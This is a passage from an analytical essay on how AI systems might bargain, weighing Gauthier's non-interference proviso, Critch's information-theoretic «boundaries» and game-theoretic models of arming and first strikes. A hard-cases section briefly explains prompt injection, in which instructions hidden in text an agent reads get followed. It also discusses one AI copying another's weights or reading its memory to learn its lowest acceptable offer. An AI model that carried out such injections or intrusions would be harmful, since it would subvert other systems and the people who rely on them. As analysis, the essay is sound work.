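Koons then considers an argument for the Lockean baseline that does not depend on whether coerced terms would last. If people divide gains according to how they would do in a fight, they have a reason to prepare for one. In his example, two people who adopt the Lockean standard gain nothing from predation, so they avoid it and get 3 each. Under the Hobbesian standard, someone who preys on a peaceful partner gets 4 and the partner gets 1. So they prey on each other and get 2 each. Since both prefer 3 to 2, they should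 choose the Lockean standard before they start.

Koons replies that a Hobbesian baseline could be how each party would do in a hypothetical conflict fought with native abilities alone, ignoring everything they had spent on weapons and defences. The naturally stronger party would still get more, but nobody could improve their position by arming.

This shows that wanting to avoid wasteful arming is not enough to single out non-interference. But the proposal gives up the main attraction of the Hobbesian baseline, which was that the baseline described what would happen if someone left. If A has already built its weapons, it can expect 36 from raiding, whatever it would have won without them. It therefore has the same reason to reject a baseline that ignores its weapons as to reject non-interference. The proposal would also be hard to apply to AI systems, since it is unclear which of a system's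 abilities count as native when developers built or trained all of them.

Koons also considers what happens if the weak join forces. Suppose one person is strong but unproductive, and two others are weak but productive. The two could combine to kill or confine the strong one, so they bargain as a unit. Each of them gets 2 without the strong person, 3 from a deal on Lockean terms, and 1 from a deal on Hobbesian terms. They can therefore refuse the Hobbesian terms. The strong person gets nothing without a deal and so has to accept the Lockean terms.

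Koons thinks this supports a limit on claims rather than the Lockean baseline. Under that limit, nobody can claim so much that the others would do better without them. He argues that as a group grows, each member's share approaches what that member adds, and the choice of baseline matters less. This does not help when only two parties negotiate. Alliances can also hurt the weak. In another of Koons's examples, three people would get 2 each if they bargained separately, but two of them can form a permanent bloc first and raise their own shares to 3, leaving the third with 1.5.

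### Why a hypothetical bargain should bind anyone

Gauthier's parties never actually bargain under the proviso. David Hume argued against theories based on a historical contract by saying that our ancestors' consent does not bind us. Ronald Dworkin made the related objection that a hypothetical agreement isn't an agreement at all. I might have bought flood insurance last year if someone had offered it on good terms, but I don't owe anyone the premium now.

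According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some contractarians reply that the contract is a thought experiment about what practical rationality requires of people who can benefit from agreeing, and isn't meant to bind anyone directly. This answers the objection only if the result applies to people as they are. A knows that it is A, and that it can raid B profitably. To show that A should accept 55, we have to show that accepting will serve A better than its alternatives. A has such a reason to accept if B can credibly commit to refusing worse terms, or if other partners will shun A for raiding. The hypothetical bargain adds nothing to that reason, except perhaps a standard for everyone to coordinate on.

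In 2013 Gauthier replaced the theory's bargaining maximisers with rational cooperators, who look for outcomes in which no party can do better without another doing worse. Among these, they choose the one in which the party that gets the smallest proportion of its possible gain gets as large a proportion as possible. People who already reason this way have little difficulty agreeing. But the revision moves the disputed step into the definition of rationality, and a party that simply maximises its own payoff can reject that definition.

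Torek notes that for Gauthier, maximisers have reason to accept the proviso only to the extent that they expect to benefit from cooperating. If cooperation produces 100 units, A gets 55 by bargaining from the non-interference baseline, well above the 36 it gets from raiding. If cooperation produced only 60, A's share would be 35, and it would do better to raid. The proviso therefore protects B from a purely self-interested A only if the total is more than 62, and even then only if A has no better terms available.

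Critics of contractarianism often make this point about severely disabled people, the global poor and animals, whom the theory may exclude from justice because they have too little to offer and cannot threaten to disrupt the arrangement. This is hard to accept in a moral theory, but it may well be right as a prediction about self-interested parties. It means that a weak party's protection under the proviso can disappear if the stronger party stops needing it.

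### Non-interference as a fair starting point

Gauthier's second argument works better as an appeal to fairness than to self-interest. He imagines an "ideal actor" who wants the best for herself but has to choose principles without knowing which person in society she is. Gauthier thinks she would prohibit anyone from benefiting by making others worse off, because she might be on either side. The earlier calculation gave a similar result for parties who didn't know which of them would be stronger. But A knows that it is stronger, so it could accept this argument and still doubt that starting from non-interference serves its interests.

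Even as a claim about fairness, the argument supports excluding threats better than it justifies what each party holds. Lehning objects that the proviso gives people rights to their talents and the fruits of their labour before any agreement, and that the rest of the theory follows from this. He suggests that the parties should first agree on the rights and then on how to divide the gains. Gauthier answers that the parties must be defined before they can bargain, and that what each could do alone provides a definition that isn't arbitrary.

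Rawls would not grant even that, because he saw no sense in working out how well people would do outside society and then adjusting their benefits to match. An ideal actor who accepted his view might divide the 100 units equally, ignoring the difference between holdings of 30 and 20.

Torek objects that the proviso doesn't support existing holdings. He uses another of Buchanan's examples, in which a scarce good falls from the sky onto two people. Gauthier thinks each should keep what falls on them. But if you had not been there, your portion would have landed on the ground, and I could have picked it up. Taking it from you leaves me no better off than if you were absent, so the proviso does not forbid it.

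The same reasoning applies to anything made from scarce natural resources. If you farm the best land and I have to use poorer land, Gauthier's proviso, as Torek reads it, lets me take enough of your crop to make up the difference, because without you I would have had the better land. Non-interference would let you keep the whole crop.

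## What counts as non-interference between AI systems

In the examples so far, A and B each hold a known number of units, so what leaving each other alone would mean is obvious. With real AI systems, someone has to decide what belongs to each system and which actions disturb it. Critch proposes basing these decisions on the boundaries that already separate one system from another.

### From a missing zero to a boundary

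The proposal starts from the fact that utility scales have no natural zero. Doubling A's payoffs of 30 and 55 and adding 100 gives 160 and 210, which represent the same preferences, so the numbers can't identify the outcome in which B leaves A alone. Game theory doesn't identify it either, because a very large range of outcomes can be stable when parties meet repeatedly or can talk and make commitments.

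Bargaining solutions take the disagreement point as given, but Critch argues that a fallback stays fixed only if something protects it from the negotiation. For many people, that protection is a home they can go back to. On this view, norms such as minding your own business also simplify bargaining, because they give each person a stable fallback.

Critch defines a boundary as a layer that physically or cognitively separates a living system from its surroundings. Examples include cell membranes, skin, garden fences, national borders and computer network firewalls. Critch wants these separations to exist in the world, not just in the opinion of the system they enclose.

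The disagreement point depends on what protects the parties' boundaries before the talks start. If a strong physical barrier separates the parties, each can disengage and use what it has on its own side. Without a barrier, a social convention may protect the boundary. Without a convention either, Critch asks whether the parties would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries behind a veil of ignorance, before they knew which position they would occupy. If so, they might already have reached a kind of agreement without communicating, each by working out what the other would also accept. Critch presents this as a research idea, not an established result.

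A barrier works even against a party that has agreed to nothing, so it can make non-interference the actual outcome when talks fail. A convention does this only while breaking it would leave a party worse off. The veil of ignorance doesn't reduce either party's ability to attack, so by itself it can only provide a reason to choose a baseline for dividing gains.

It is also unclear whether strangers would arrive at the same rule. *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026) describes a thought experiment in which members of very different civilisations say whether some behaviour is good or bad, and everyone knows that everyone is trying to give the most common answer. Simple, general answers have an advantage, as the Eiffel Tower does for two people who agree to meet in Paris without saying where. A commenter on the paper objects that the result depends on how one asks the question.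 A civilisation that steals from outsiders might agree that "stealing is bad" is the expected answer. But it might also find it more natural to ask about insiders and outsiders separately, and expect agreement that stealing from insiders is bad and stealing from outsiders is good. AI systems could likewise converge on respecting the boundaries of partners but not those of rivals.

What counts as non-interference between AI systems would probably depend largely on convention. Encryption and firewalls can protect a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. But a system's holdings might also include rented computers, money, contracts and customers, which have no natural boundary like a skin around them. *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024) is a dialogue between Chris Lakin and the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple (davidad). A commenter on the dialogue points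 out that property rights allow several possible boundaries, and that people choose among them by law and custom, with widely varying results.

### A definition in terms of information

Critch's later essay *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022) formally defines a system's boundary. At each moment, the definition divides the world into the system's interior, its outputs, its inputs and the environment. The interior mainly controls the outputs, and the environment mainly controls the inputs. The outputs and inputs together make up the boundary.

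Ideally, this boundary is a directed Markov blanket. It is a blanket because the interior and the environment affect each other only through it, and directed because influence comes in through the inputs and goes out through the outputs. Real boundaries are imperfect, so Critch measures two kinds of leak from one time step, t, to the next:

infiltration = Mut(interior and outputs at t+1; environment at t | interior, outputs and inputs at t)

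exfiltration = Mut(inputs and environment at t+1; interior at t | outputs, inputs and environment at t)

Mut(X; Y | Z) is the number of bits that Y reveals about X to someone who already knows Z. One can then combine the values across time steps, for instance by taking their average or maximum.

Suppose A tosses a coin and writes the result directly into B's memory. Someone who knew only B's interior, outputs and inputs could not have predicted the change, but someone who also knew the result of the toss could have, so infiltration is one bit. If A instead sends B the result as a message, infiltration is zero, because the message is one of B's inputs. Similarly, A causes 128 bits of exfiltration if it reads a random 128-bit encryption key out of B's memory, and none if B chooses to send the key.

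The definition also requires the system to make decisions that maintain this arrangement. A decision rule describes what the system will do next, given its interior, outputs and inputs, and it can be perfectly accurate only if infiltration is zero. Under this definition, a system can consent to having its boundary crossed. In Critch's example, two single-celled organisms open their membranes to exchange DNA. Material crosses both boundaries, but neither organism violates the other's boundary as long as each opens its membrane according to its own decision rule.

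Non-interference can be defined without reference to what the parties want. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3b*, expects boundaries to play a special role in bargaining, mainly because both sides can often observe them by counting bits of information but can only infer preferences from behaviour. Critch also suspects that groups of living systems tend to develop standard ways of respecting boundaries, but calls this speculation.

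Finding the boundaries is harder in practice. *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (Zarncke, 2025) describes a program that looks for them in unlabelled data from simple simulated agents. The program merged agents into one when they shared resources or behaved identically, like solar panels responding to the same sunlight. The method also needs data on the agents' interiors, which rivals in a negotiation have good reason to hide. All real boundaries leak, so someone has to choose how much leakage to tolerate.

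Even the division into inputs and outputs is open to dispute. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher whose work on agents resembles Critch's, expects that both sides, or neither, will seem to control some parts of a boundary. Critch would assign each part to whichever side controls more of it, using the Shapley value, a standard formula for dividing credit.

A count of bits is also a poor measure of harm. The encryption key is only 128 bits long, but stealing it could expose everything B has. Copying a gigabyte of random noise out of B's memory would count as more than 60 million times as much interference, yet it might do no damage.

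### Hard cases

Anything A does to B raises two questions, which often have different answers: whether information crosses B's boundary other than through B's inputs and outputs, and whether B ends up with less if there is no deal.

| What A does | Crosses B's boundary? | Lowers B's fallback? |
|---|---|---|
| Uses computing power that B shares | Yes, somewhat | Yes |
| Wins B's users with a better product | No | Yes |
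| Persuades B to change its goals | No | Depends on the goals |
| Copies B's weights | Yes | Only if A uses the copy against B |
| Reads B's memory to learn its lowest acceptable offer | Yes | No |
| Stops answering queries that B relies on | No | Yes |

If A and B run on the same machines, B's next state depends on how much processing time A leaves for it. This dependence is infiltration by Critch's definition, even if neither system means any harm. Lakin and Dalrymple agree that boundaries would not cover everything that keeps people safe, and that clean air and water would probably need separate rules. A separate rule for A and B might give each a quota of processing time, so that A interferes only when it exceeds its quota. But each system's quota is then part of what it holds at the disagreement point, so the size of the quota affects the split.

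Whether competition for users counts as non-interference can matter just as much. Suppose 8 of B's 20 units come from customers who would switch to A if A offered them a better product. If competing for them counts as non-interference, the fallbacks become 38 for A and 12 for B, and the Nash solution gives A 63 and B 37, instead of 55 and 45. Critch's definition permits such competition, and Gauthier's proviso probably does too, since A would have those customers if B did not exist.

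Persuasion reaches B through its inputs, so it causes no infiltration. But Critch regards letting someone change your preferences as opening a boundary, and notes that nobody has a rule for when to change preferences that is comparable to Bayes' theorem for beliefs. Asking whether B consented does not help much. In a prompt-injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read, and the agent follows them. If the agent's decision rule is defined as whatever it does with each input, it has consented to every manipulation that works. To call the attack a violation, one has to identify the agent's own rule by some means other than counting bits of infiltration.

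Quantity raises a similar difficulty. One query to B's servers is ordinary contact, while a billion at once could shut them down, even though all of them arrive through B's inputs. A commenter on the dialogue raises the same problem with toxins, asking whether it is acceptable to breathe out carbon dioxide near someone, or to put a little alcohol in their food, or a lot. The commenter could not think of a single rule that would cover all of these cases.

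If A copies B's weights, it clearly crosses B's boundary, but the harm is hard to find because B still has its 20 units and may never notice. A can then run the copy in private and see which offers it would accept. Lakin remarks that the idea of a boundary stops working once one party can scan another's mind in detail and simulate it. Copies also make it harder to say how many parties there are. Zarncke's program would treat a thousand identical copies of A as one agent. If a convention instead gave every copy its own protected holdings, A would have a reason to make more copies.

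Whether A is spying on B depends on what counts as one of B's outputs. A exfiltrates information if it reads B's memory, but not if it infers the same facts from B's public behaviour, because that information left through B's outputs. B's electricity use can also reveal something about what B is computing. Whether A may monitor it depends on whether electricity use counts as an output.

### When doing nothing blocks the other side

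Suppose 12 of B's 20 units depend on a database that A maintains, and maintaining it lowers A's own payoff by 2. If leaving B alone means keeping the database running, the fallbacks stay at (30, 20) and the split at 55/45. If A may stop, the fallbacks become (32, 8) and the split becomes 62/38. No information crosses B's boundary when A shuts the database down. But B does lose part of what Critch, in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, calls its niche, meaning surroundings hospitable enough for a system to keep functioning. The definition doesn't specify who has to provide a system's niche.

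Whether withdrawing a service counts as interference can also depend on the kind of service. If A hosts B on its own machines and switches them off, A directly affects B's interior, even though A is only deciding how to use its own property.

Either answer gives A an awkward incentive. If A may withdraw the database at will, it can profit by first making B dependent on the database, perhaps by offering it at a low price. A has a reason not to offer the database at all if it may never withdraw it. A notice period might be a reasonable compromise. If it gave B time to arrange a replacement for 3 units, the fallbacks would be (32, 17) and the split 57.5/42.5.

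A rule against crossing boundaries creates no duty to help. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* quotes Dalrymple on a related point about people. An AI that had to preserve boundaries could protect people from violence or pandemics, but probably not from cancer, because cancer takes place inside the boundary. Likewise, if a fault in B's own software were deleting B's data, A could do nothing and still count as not interfering.

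But inaction can block someone as surely as action, as the philosopher Paul Viminitz shows with the example of a parked car. If my car is parked across your driveway, I can trap you by leaving it there. If you push it aside, you are the one who has touched someone else's property, so a simple rule against crossing boundaries makes you the aggressor. To conclude that I am the aggressor instead, we have to know who has a right to use that stretch of road. A program on a shared computer can block others in much the same way, by reserving a file or a processor and making them wait until it releases it.

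### Incentives that the line creates

Suppose both systems expect the line to protect whatever each holds on 1 January. If A takes 10 units from B in December, the fallbacks become (40, 10). If the two can still produce 100 units together, the Nash solution gives A 65 and B 35. A's share rises by the full 10 units, half because A's fallback rose and half because B's fell. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the split moves from 50.6/49.4 to 56.7/43.3. A gains only about 6 units, because it can use at most 65 and now has less to gain from a deal.

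A also gains by taking something that belonged to nobody. If A claimed 10 unowned units that were already part of the 100, the fallbacks would be (40, 20) and the Nash solution would give A 60. The better the protection after 1 January, the more confident A can be of keeping what it took before then.

The parties could use their holdings on some past date instead. That removes the reason to grab more now, provided they ignore or reverse any changes in holdings since then. But it does nothing about earlier grabs, and each party will argue for the date that suits it.

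Once non-interference is defined, A still gains half a unit for every unit it removes from B's fallback by permitted means. It might buy up electricity that B needs, or keep the number of queries it sends to B's servers just under the limit. Diffractor described this incentive to invent new harms, which here applies only to harms the definition misses. If both sides' losses count toward the baseline, such a harm, like a threat, benefits A whenever B loses more from it than A does.

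If crossing the line forfeits its protection, each side will also want to show that the other crossed first, and they can argue over what each consented to. Dalrymple points out that a guardian of boundaries who ignored consent would stop a surgeon from operating on a willing patient. But consent usually has limits. In one of Critch's examples, an electrician you let in to repair your thermostat may not use it to send emails from your account. Similarly, B might give A access to repair a database, and they might then disagree about whether A looked at more than the repair required.

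A count of bits also doesn't distinguish an attack from an accident. In *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, Demski, an AI alignment researcher, says he would like a mathematical definition of trying not to violate another agent's boundary. He later withdrew a broader criticism of Markov blankets.

It may also be unclear which system interfered first. Critch's definition uses a single clock for the whole world, which Dalrymple calls clearly inadequate. Dalrymple would rather order events by cause and effect. Suppose A and B break into each other's systems from distant data centres, before news of either intrusion could reach the other side. On Dalrymple's ordering, neither intrusion came first, so a rule that punishes the first intruder would not determine whom to punish.

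### If a breach leads to more bargaining

All of this assumes that a failed negotiation leaves the parties at their boundaries. In a comment on Critch's essay, Vladimir Nesov suggests there may instead be a hierarchy of bargains. If an encounter would violate the parties' boundaries, it escalates from trade towards conflict, and they can try to bargain again from tighter, less comfortable boundaries. If that fails, they escalate further. Nesov thinks this might continue until the parties can no longer judge how good or bad the outcomes are.

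This would change the split. Suppose that breaching the (30, 20) boundary leaves A and B able to protect only their core systems, worth 20 to A and 5 to B, and that the conflict reduces what they can produce together from 100 to 90. If they bargain again from (20, 5), the Nash solution gives A 52.5 and B 37.5. Both can foresee this during the original talks, so their real disagreement point in those talks is (52.5, 37.5). An immediate deal saves 10 units, which they share equally, so A gets 57.5 and B gets 42.5.

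The original boundary no longer affects the split. A's advantage of 15 comes entirely from the difference between 20 and 5. With more levels, the split would depend only on the last boundary at which the parties expected to bargain, as long as they use the Nash solution each time and can divide the total freely. The non-interference outcome of (30, 20) determines the split only if both expect a failed negotiation to stop there, which depends on whether either would gain by breaching the original boundary.

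## Models of arming before a negotiation

In Nash's model, threats use up no resources as long as talks succeed. But a party usually has to build the means of attack before it can threaten anyone, and it doesn't get back the resources it used when the talks end in a deal. Two parties that bargain from a threat point could therefore reach agreement every time and still waste much of what they had to share.

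How much the parties waste on arming depends on the rule they expect to use for dividing the gains. *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) compares three rules by how much waste each causes. If the disagreement point and the feasible set are fixed, a change of rule that helps one party hurts the other. But when the parties choose how much to arm, the rule also affects how much is left to divide, so one rule can leave both parties better off than another.

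### Weapons, labour and contested land

Two parties claim the same piece of land. Each may also have secure land of its own, and each divides a fixed amount of human capital between making weapons and productive labour. Land and labour together produce a consumer good, and each extra unit of land adds less than the one before. The parties choose at the same time how many weapons to make, and they can't sign an enforceable contract to limit that number. Then they either fight over the disputed land or divide it by a rule both already know.

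If they fight, the winner takes all the contested land. Write p for a party's chance of winning, which rises with its own weapons and falls with the other's, and F(land, labour) for what it produces. Its war payoff is

p × F(own land + contested land, labour) + (1 − p) × F(own land, labour).

Weapons therefore raise p but reduce the labour a party has left, whether or not it fights. Anbarci and colleagues suggest that the model also fits lawsuits, with legal spending in place of guns and a trial in place of a war.

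Suppose the contested land is 100 units, neither party has land of its own, and each has 100 units of human capital. Output is the square root of land times labour, and a party's chance of winning a war is its share of all the weapons. If both have the same negligible number of weapons, each has an even chance of producing 100 or nothing, so each party's expected payoff from war is 50. Splitting the land evenly gives each about 71, so both prefer a deal. Either would accept as little as 25 units of land, which yields 50. The other would then get 75 units, so each party's ideal payoff is about 87.

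### The three rules

Write U for a party's war payoff, W for its ideal payoff and V for what it gets under the rule. The split-the-surplus rule gives both parties the same gain over their war payoffs:

V1 − U1 = V2 − U2.

The equal sacrifice rule makes both fall short of their ideal payoffs by the same amount:

W1 − V1 = W2 − V2.

The third rule is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, with the war payoffs as the disagreement point.

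The table applies these rules and the Nash solution to the example. The second column shows how much land a party would get if it had 60 per cent of the weapons and building them took no labour. The other two show what happens when building weapons takes labour and both parties choose how many to build.

| Rule | Land for a party with 60% of the weapons | Weapons each party builds | Final payoff of each |
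|---|---|---|---|
| Split-the-surplus | 64.0 | 45.3 | 52.3 |
| Nash solution | 60.9 | 35.4 | 56.9 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 60.7 | 35.0 | 57.0 |
| Equal sacrifice | 58.2 | 26.8 | 60.5 |

Anbarci and colleagues prove the same ranking for identical parties under fairly general assumptions about production and war. Split-the-surplus leads to the most weapons and the lowest payoffs, equal sacrifice leads to the fewest weapons and the highest payoffs, and Kalai–Smorodinsky falls in between. Their proof omits the Nash solution because it is hard to compare with the others algebraically, but in their simulations it behaves much like Kalai–Smorodinsky, as it does here.

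Under every rule, the two sides' weapons cancel out and each party gets half the land. Without any weapons, each would produce 71. Split-the-surplus reduces that output by about a quarter, and equal sacrifice reduces it by about a seventh. Under either rule, each party still does better than if both had prepared for war and fought it, when each would have put 50 into weapons and expected to end up with 35.

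### Why sensitivity to war payoffs leads to more weapons

The difference between the parties' final payoffs equals the difference between their war payoffs under the split-the-surplus rule, and the difference between their ideal payoffs under equal sacrifice. Weapons affect ideal payoffs less than they affect war payoffs.

Suppose both parties in the example start with the same negligible number of weapons, and one party's chance of winning then rises by a percentage point. Its war payoff rises by 1 and the other's falls by 1, so split-the-surplus makes their final payoffs differ by 2. The ideal payoffs change by only 0.58 each, because at its ideal a party already has 75 units of land and another unit would add little to its output. Equal sacrifice therefore makes the final payoffs differ by only about 1.15. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution uses both war payoffs and ideal payoffs, and for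 identical parties its response to an extra weapon is a weighted average of the other two solutions' responses.

A party that moves labour into weapons produces less on whatever land it gets, and the rules also divide this loss differently. In the example, split-the-surplus makes up for part of the loss by giving that party more land, so the other party bears some of it. Equal sacrifice gives the arming party less land, because losing labour hurts a party most when it has a lot of land to work, and so lowers its ideal payoff by more than its actual payoff.

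Anbarci and colleagues use this to explain why diplomats so often condemn threats while their own governments arm. The condemnation may be hypocritical, but it could also help maintain a norm that makes settlements less sensitive to force, and such a norm would save both sides money. The model doesn't explain how such a norm arises, because it takes as given that the parties have a rule and follow it.

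### Where equal sacrifice loses its advantage

The ranking can fail when the parties are very different. In earlier simulations, Anbarci and colleagues varied each party's secure land, human capital and quality of technology. No rule was best for both parties when these differences were substantial or when the contested land was unimportant. Neither split-the-surplus nor Kalai–Smorodinsky was ever best for both.

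When the parties are unequal, the rule affects how much land each gets as well as how much they waste on weapons. A strong party may prefer a rule that rewards weapons, because its larger share makes up for the waste.

Equal sacrifice also has no advantage if the parties can divide their payoffs freely. In the example of A and B, with 100 units to share and no limit on what A can use, A's ideal payoff is 100 minus B's fallback, and B's ideal payoff is 100 minus A's fallback. Their ideal payoffs therefore differ by the same amount as their fallbacks. Equal sacrifice then gives the same split as split-the-surplus and the Nash solution, so it rewards weapons just as much.

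If A can use only 65 units, equal sacrifice no longer matches the other rules. A's ideal payoff is 65 whether B's fallback is 20 or 0, so destroying B's 20 units doesn't raise it. From the non-interference outcome of (30, 20), equal sacrifice gives A 47.5 and B 52.5. If A threatens to give up 5 units to destroy B's 20, A's share falls to 45, because the threat lowers A's fallback, which raises B's ideal payoff. B's threat still works, since nothing limits what B can use. Equal sacrifice therefore discourages threats only when a party's ideal payoff doesn't depend much on how badly it could hurt the other.

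### When the parties also trade

Trade can have this effect, because a party that takes everything has nobody left to trade with. *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2017) models two equal countries that each start with the same amount of a resource. Each turns part of it into weapons, and the rest goes into a common pool. In a war, one side wins the whole pool and the two never trade. In a settlement, they divide the pool, each makes a different good from its share, and they trade.

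The gains from trade depend on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one country's good can replace the other's. It is always above 1 in the model. When σ is close to 1, each country badly needs the other's good. When it is very large, the two goods are almost the same and trade is hardly worth the trouble. If the countries split the pool equally, trade multiplies the value of each half by

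2^(1/(σ − 1)).

At σ = 2 the multiplier is 2, so half the pool with trade is worth as much to a country as the whole pool without it. The country prefers half the pool with trade when σ is below 2, and the whole pool without trade when σ is above 2.

The next table applies the formulas in the paper to countries that start with 100 units each.

| Rule | Weapons at σ = 1.6 | Weapons at σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
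| Equal sacrifice | 0 | 31.5 |
| Nash solution | 7.2 | 36.7 |
| Split-the-surplus | 0 or 24.0 | 41.4 |
| War | 50 | 50 |

When the gains from trade are small, as at σ = 3, every rule leads to some arming, and the rules rank as Anbarci and colleagues found. When the gains are large, equal sacrifice supports peace without weapons. At σ = 1.6, a country that could pick any share would take only about three quarters of the pool, because it wants the other country to produce something worth buying. The remaining quarter, after trade, is worth more to the other country than certain victory in a war. Weapons therefore can't change either country's ideal payoff, so under equal sacrifice neither country has a reason to build them. Garfinkel and Syropoulos find that this holds up to σ = 2.

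Split-the-surplus can also support peace without weapons, but only when σ is between 1.5 and 2. Suppose A has a few weapons and B has none. A would be certain to win a war, so the rule must leave A better off than B by the value of the whole pool. When σ is just below 2, A must get nearly everything, which destroys most of the gains from trade, so A would have done better to stay unarmed and take half. When σ is lower, the gains from trade are large enough to give A that advantage while B keeps a useful share. At σ = 1.5, A would get eight ninths of the pool, which after trade is worth as much to A as an equal half. Below 1.5, A gains by arming, so the rule no longer supports peace without weapons.

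Even when σ is between 1.5 and 2, the countries may end up armed. If each expects the other to arm, both do, which is why the table gives two figures for split-the-surplus at σ = 1.6. Garfinkel and Syropoulos think the countries would talk and settle on the unarmed outcome, since both prefer it. That seems plausible for parties that trust each other's statements about weapons, but it is less certain for rivals that can hide their weapons.

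The Nash solution always leads to some arming, because any change in the war payoffs moves the point at which the product of the gains is largest. But at σ = 1.25, each country would spend only about 0.3 of its 100 units on weapons. Large gains from trade may therefore reduce arming more than the choice between these rules does.

### A rule that ignores weapons

Weapons don't affect the split under a non-interference baseline, so parties that expect to reach a deal have no reason to arm. Garfinkel and Syropoulos use the same reasoning to explain why equal sacrifice leads to no arming when σ is below 2. In the land example, a rule that always gave each party half would leave each with 71, compared with 60.5 under equal sacrifice.

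Neither party has to accept what the rule gives it. In the 2002 and 2017 models, the parties never fight, because each rule gives both of them at least as much as they would expect from war, whatever weapons they have built. A rule that ignores war payoffs may give a party less than that. If neither party in the land example has weapons, one of them could build a few, seize all the land and produce almost 100 instead of 71. A party might therefore still arm in order to fight, even though weapons would no longer improve its bargaining position.

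Large gains from trade would prevent this. When σ is below 2, half the pool with trade is worth more than the whole pool without it, so no country would prefer fighting to a rule that always split the pool equally, however the weapons were distributed. At σ = 3, a country with more than about 71 per cent of the weapons would rather fight than accept half.

*Self-Enforcing Peace Agreements that Preserve the Status Quo* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2021) examines a peace in which each party keeps what it produces. Weapons bring no benefit under this peace, so both parties go without them, and each is then tempted to arm slightly and attack. If war destroys nothing and the parties don't trade, this temptation undermines the peace whatever their initial shares of resources. The result assumes that even the smallest weapon guarantees victory over an unarmed opponent. Attacking an AI system with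 working defences would presumably take far more resources.

Weapons could also deter attacks, even if they have no effect on the split. In the land example, about 7 units of weapons on each side would be enough. An attacker's best plan against 7 units would be to build 28, which would give it an 80 per cent chance of winning but leave it with only 72 units of labour. It would expect to get slightly less than the 68 it gets by keeping the peace. Deterrence would therefore take far fewer weapons than the 27 units that each party builds under equal sacrifice.

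But these small arsenals are hard to maintain. If A is sure that B will hold 7 units, A can cut its own arsenal to 3, because B would then have only a 70 per cent chance of winning, slightly too low to make war worthwhile. But if B expects A to hold only 3, B does better to build a larger arsenal and attack. Garfinkel and Syropoulos note that, in similar models, no fixed pair of arsenals can preserve the status quo when both sides choose at the same time. Such a peace is possible if they take turns, so that each can respond to what the other has built. To do this, AI systems would need to observe each other's offensive capabilities and have enough time to react.

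### Unequal holdings and unequal strength

Trade protects unequal parties less well. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2025), in *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace*, use a two-period version of the trade model in which the countries keep their original holdings if neither arms. They find that this outcome is possible only if σ is at most 2 and the holdings are fairly even, or exactly equal when σ is 2. The poorer country is the one tempted to arm, since it has less to lose. If it held 40 per cent of the total, as B does with 20 units to A's 30, σ would have to be below about 1.86.

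A difference in strength can cause trouble even under a rule that takes weapons into account. *Bargaining and Conflict with Up-front Investments* (Schaller and Skaperdas, 2019) models two parties contesting a prize. Each invests before it knows the other's choice, and both have to spend more if they fight. Suppose the prize is 100 and the parties face equal costs, but one is strong enough to win nine conflicts out of ten. When investments are moderately important, the results are as follows.

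| | Bargaining | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Investment by the stronger party | 9.4 | 8.1 |
| Investment by the weaker party | 9.4 | 0.9 |
| Stronger party's share or chance of winning | 75% | 90% |
| Stronger party's payoff after all costs | 65.6 | 72.9 |
| Weaker party's payoff after all costs | 15.6 | 0.1 |

If the two parties expect to bargain, the weaker one invests as much in arms as the stronger one, because this gets it a better deal. If they expect to fight, the weaker party invests almost nothing, because it has little hope of winning. The stronger party therefore does better if it can commit to fighting from the start, although it would prefer a deal once both had invested.

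Schaller and Skaperdas also tried a version in which one party makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. When the weaker party made the offer, the stronger one almost always preferred conflict. They conclude that even a slight advantage in strength leads to conflict if the bargaining rule doesn't reflect it. A non-interference baseline deliberately leaves out strength, so it could have the same problem, but their conclusion is probably too strong for this case. A single offer lets the weaker party keep everything the two gain by not fighting, while the Nash solution from a non-interference baseline splits the gains from cooperation equally between A and B.

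A compromise would be to divide gains from the non-interference baseline unless one party could do better by fighting, in which case that party would get exactly what it could expect from a fight. This treats war like the option to quit talks for good, which in Binmore and colleagues' account matters only if it is worth more than the deal. In the earlier example where only A can raid, A gets 36 a month from raiding and 55 from the baseline, so its weapons gain it nothing in the negotiation.

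They would start to matter if A could raise its war payoff above 55. Above that, each extra unit A could win by fighting would add a full unit to its share, compared with half a unit under the Nash solution from a threat point. The compromise therefore removes the reason to build a small arsenal but strengthens the reason to build a decisive one. The compromise also depends on A having to break off the talks to fight. If A can raid B while they negotiate, the raids determine the disagreement point again, and A's share rises from 55 to 64.

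## Models of first strikes: when non-interference would hold

A party that has armed to gain leverage in talks can also attack. But fighting destroys resources, so two rational parties should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why they sometimes fail to find one, and a lot of later work on war, including work on AI, starts from his answer.

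In his example, two parties can divide $100 peacefully or pay $20 each to fight for all of it, with even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. Every dispute has a split that both sides prefer to fighting if they agree on the odds, neither likes gambling with what is at stake, and they can divide it finely enough.

Two sides fighting over something indivisible could still draw lots or pay each other, so Fearon doubts that indivisibility explains many wars. Powell (2006) argues that the real problem is commitment. For instance, the loser of a draw might fight instead of accepting the result.

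That leaves two main explanations. The parties may hide how strong they are or how willing they are to fight, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal. Trust can fail because striking first gives an advantage or because one side is growing stronger.

### Two tests

Fearon illustrates the first-strike problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. Dealing with each other repeatedly doesn't help, because the one who is shot can't retaliate.

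States face the same problem when an attacker is more likely to win than a defender. Attacks that use fewer resources also leave less room for a deal, but they don't create this problem. Weapons that make both total victory and total defeat more likely may even discourage war between states that care mostly about survival.

Suppose that A and B still hold 30 and 20 units and can produce 100 together, and that A can use any amount, as in the raiding example. Either can now launch an all-out attack at a cost of 10. The winner takes all 100 units and the loser gets nothing. If pA and pB are the chances that A and B would each win by striking first, their strike payoffs are

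100pA − 10 and 100pB − 10.

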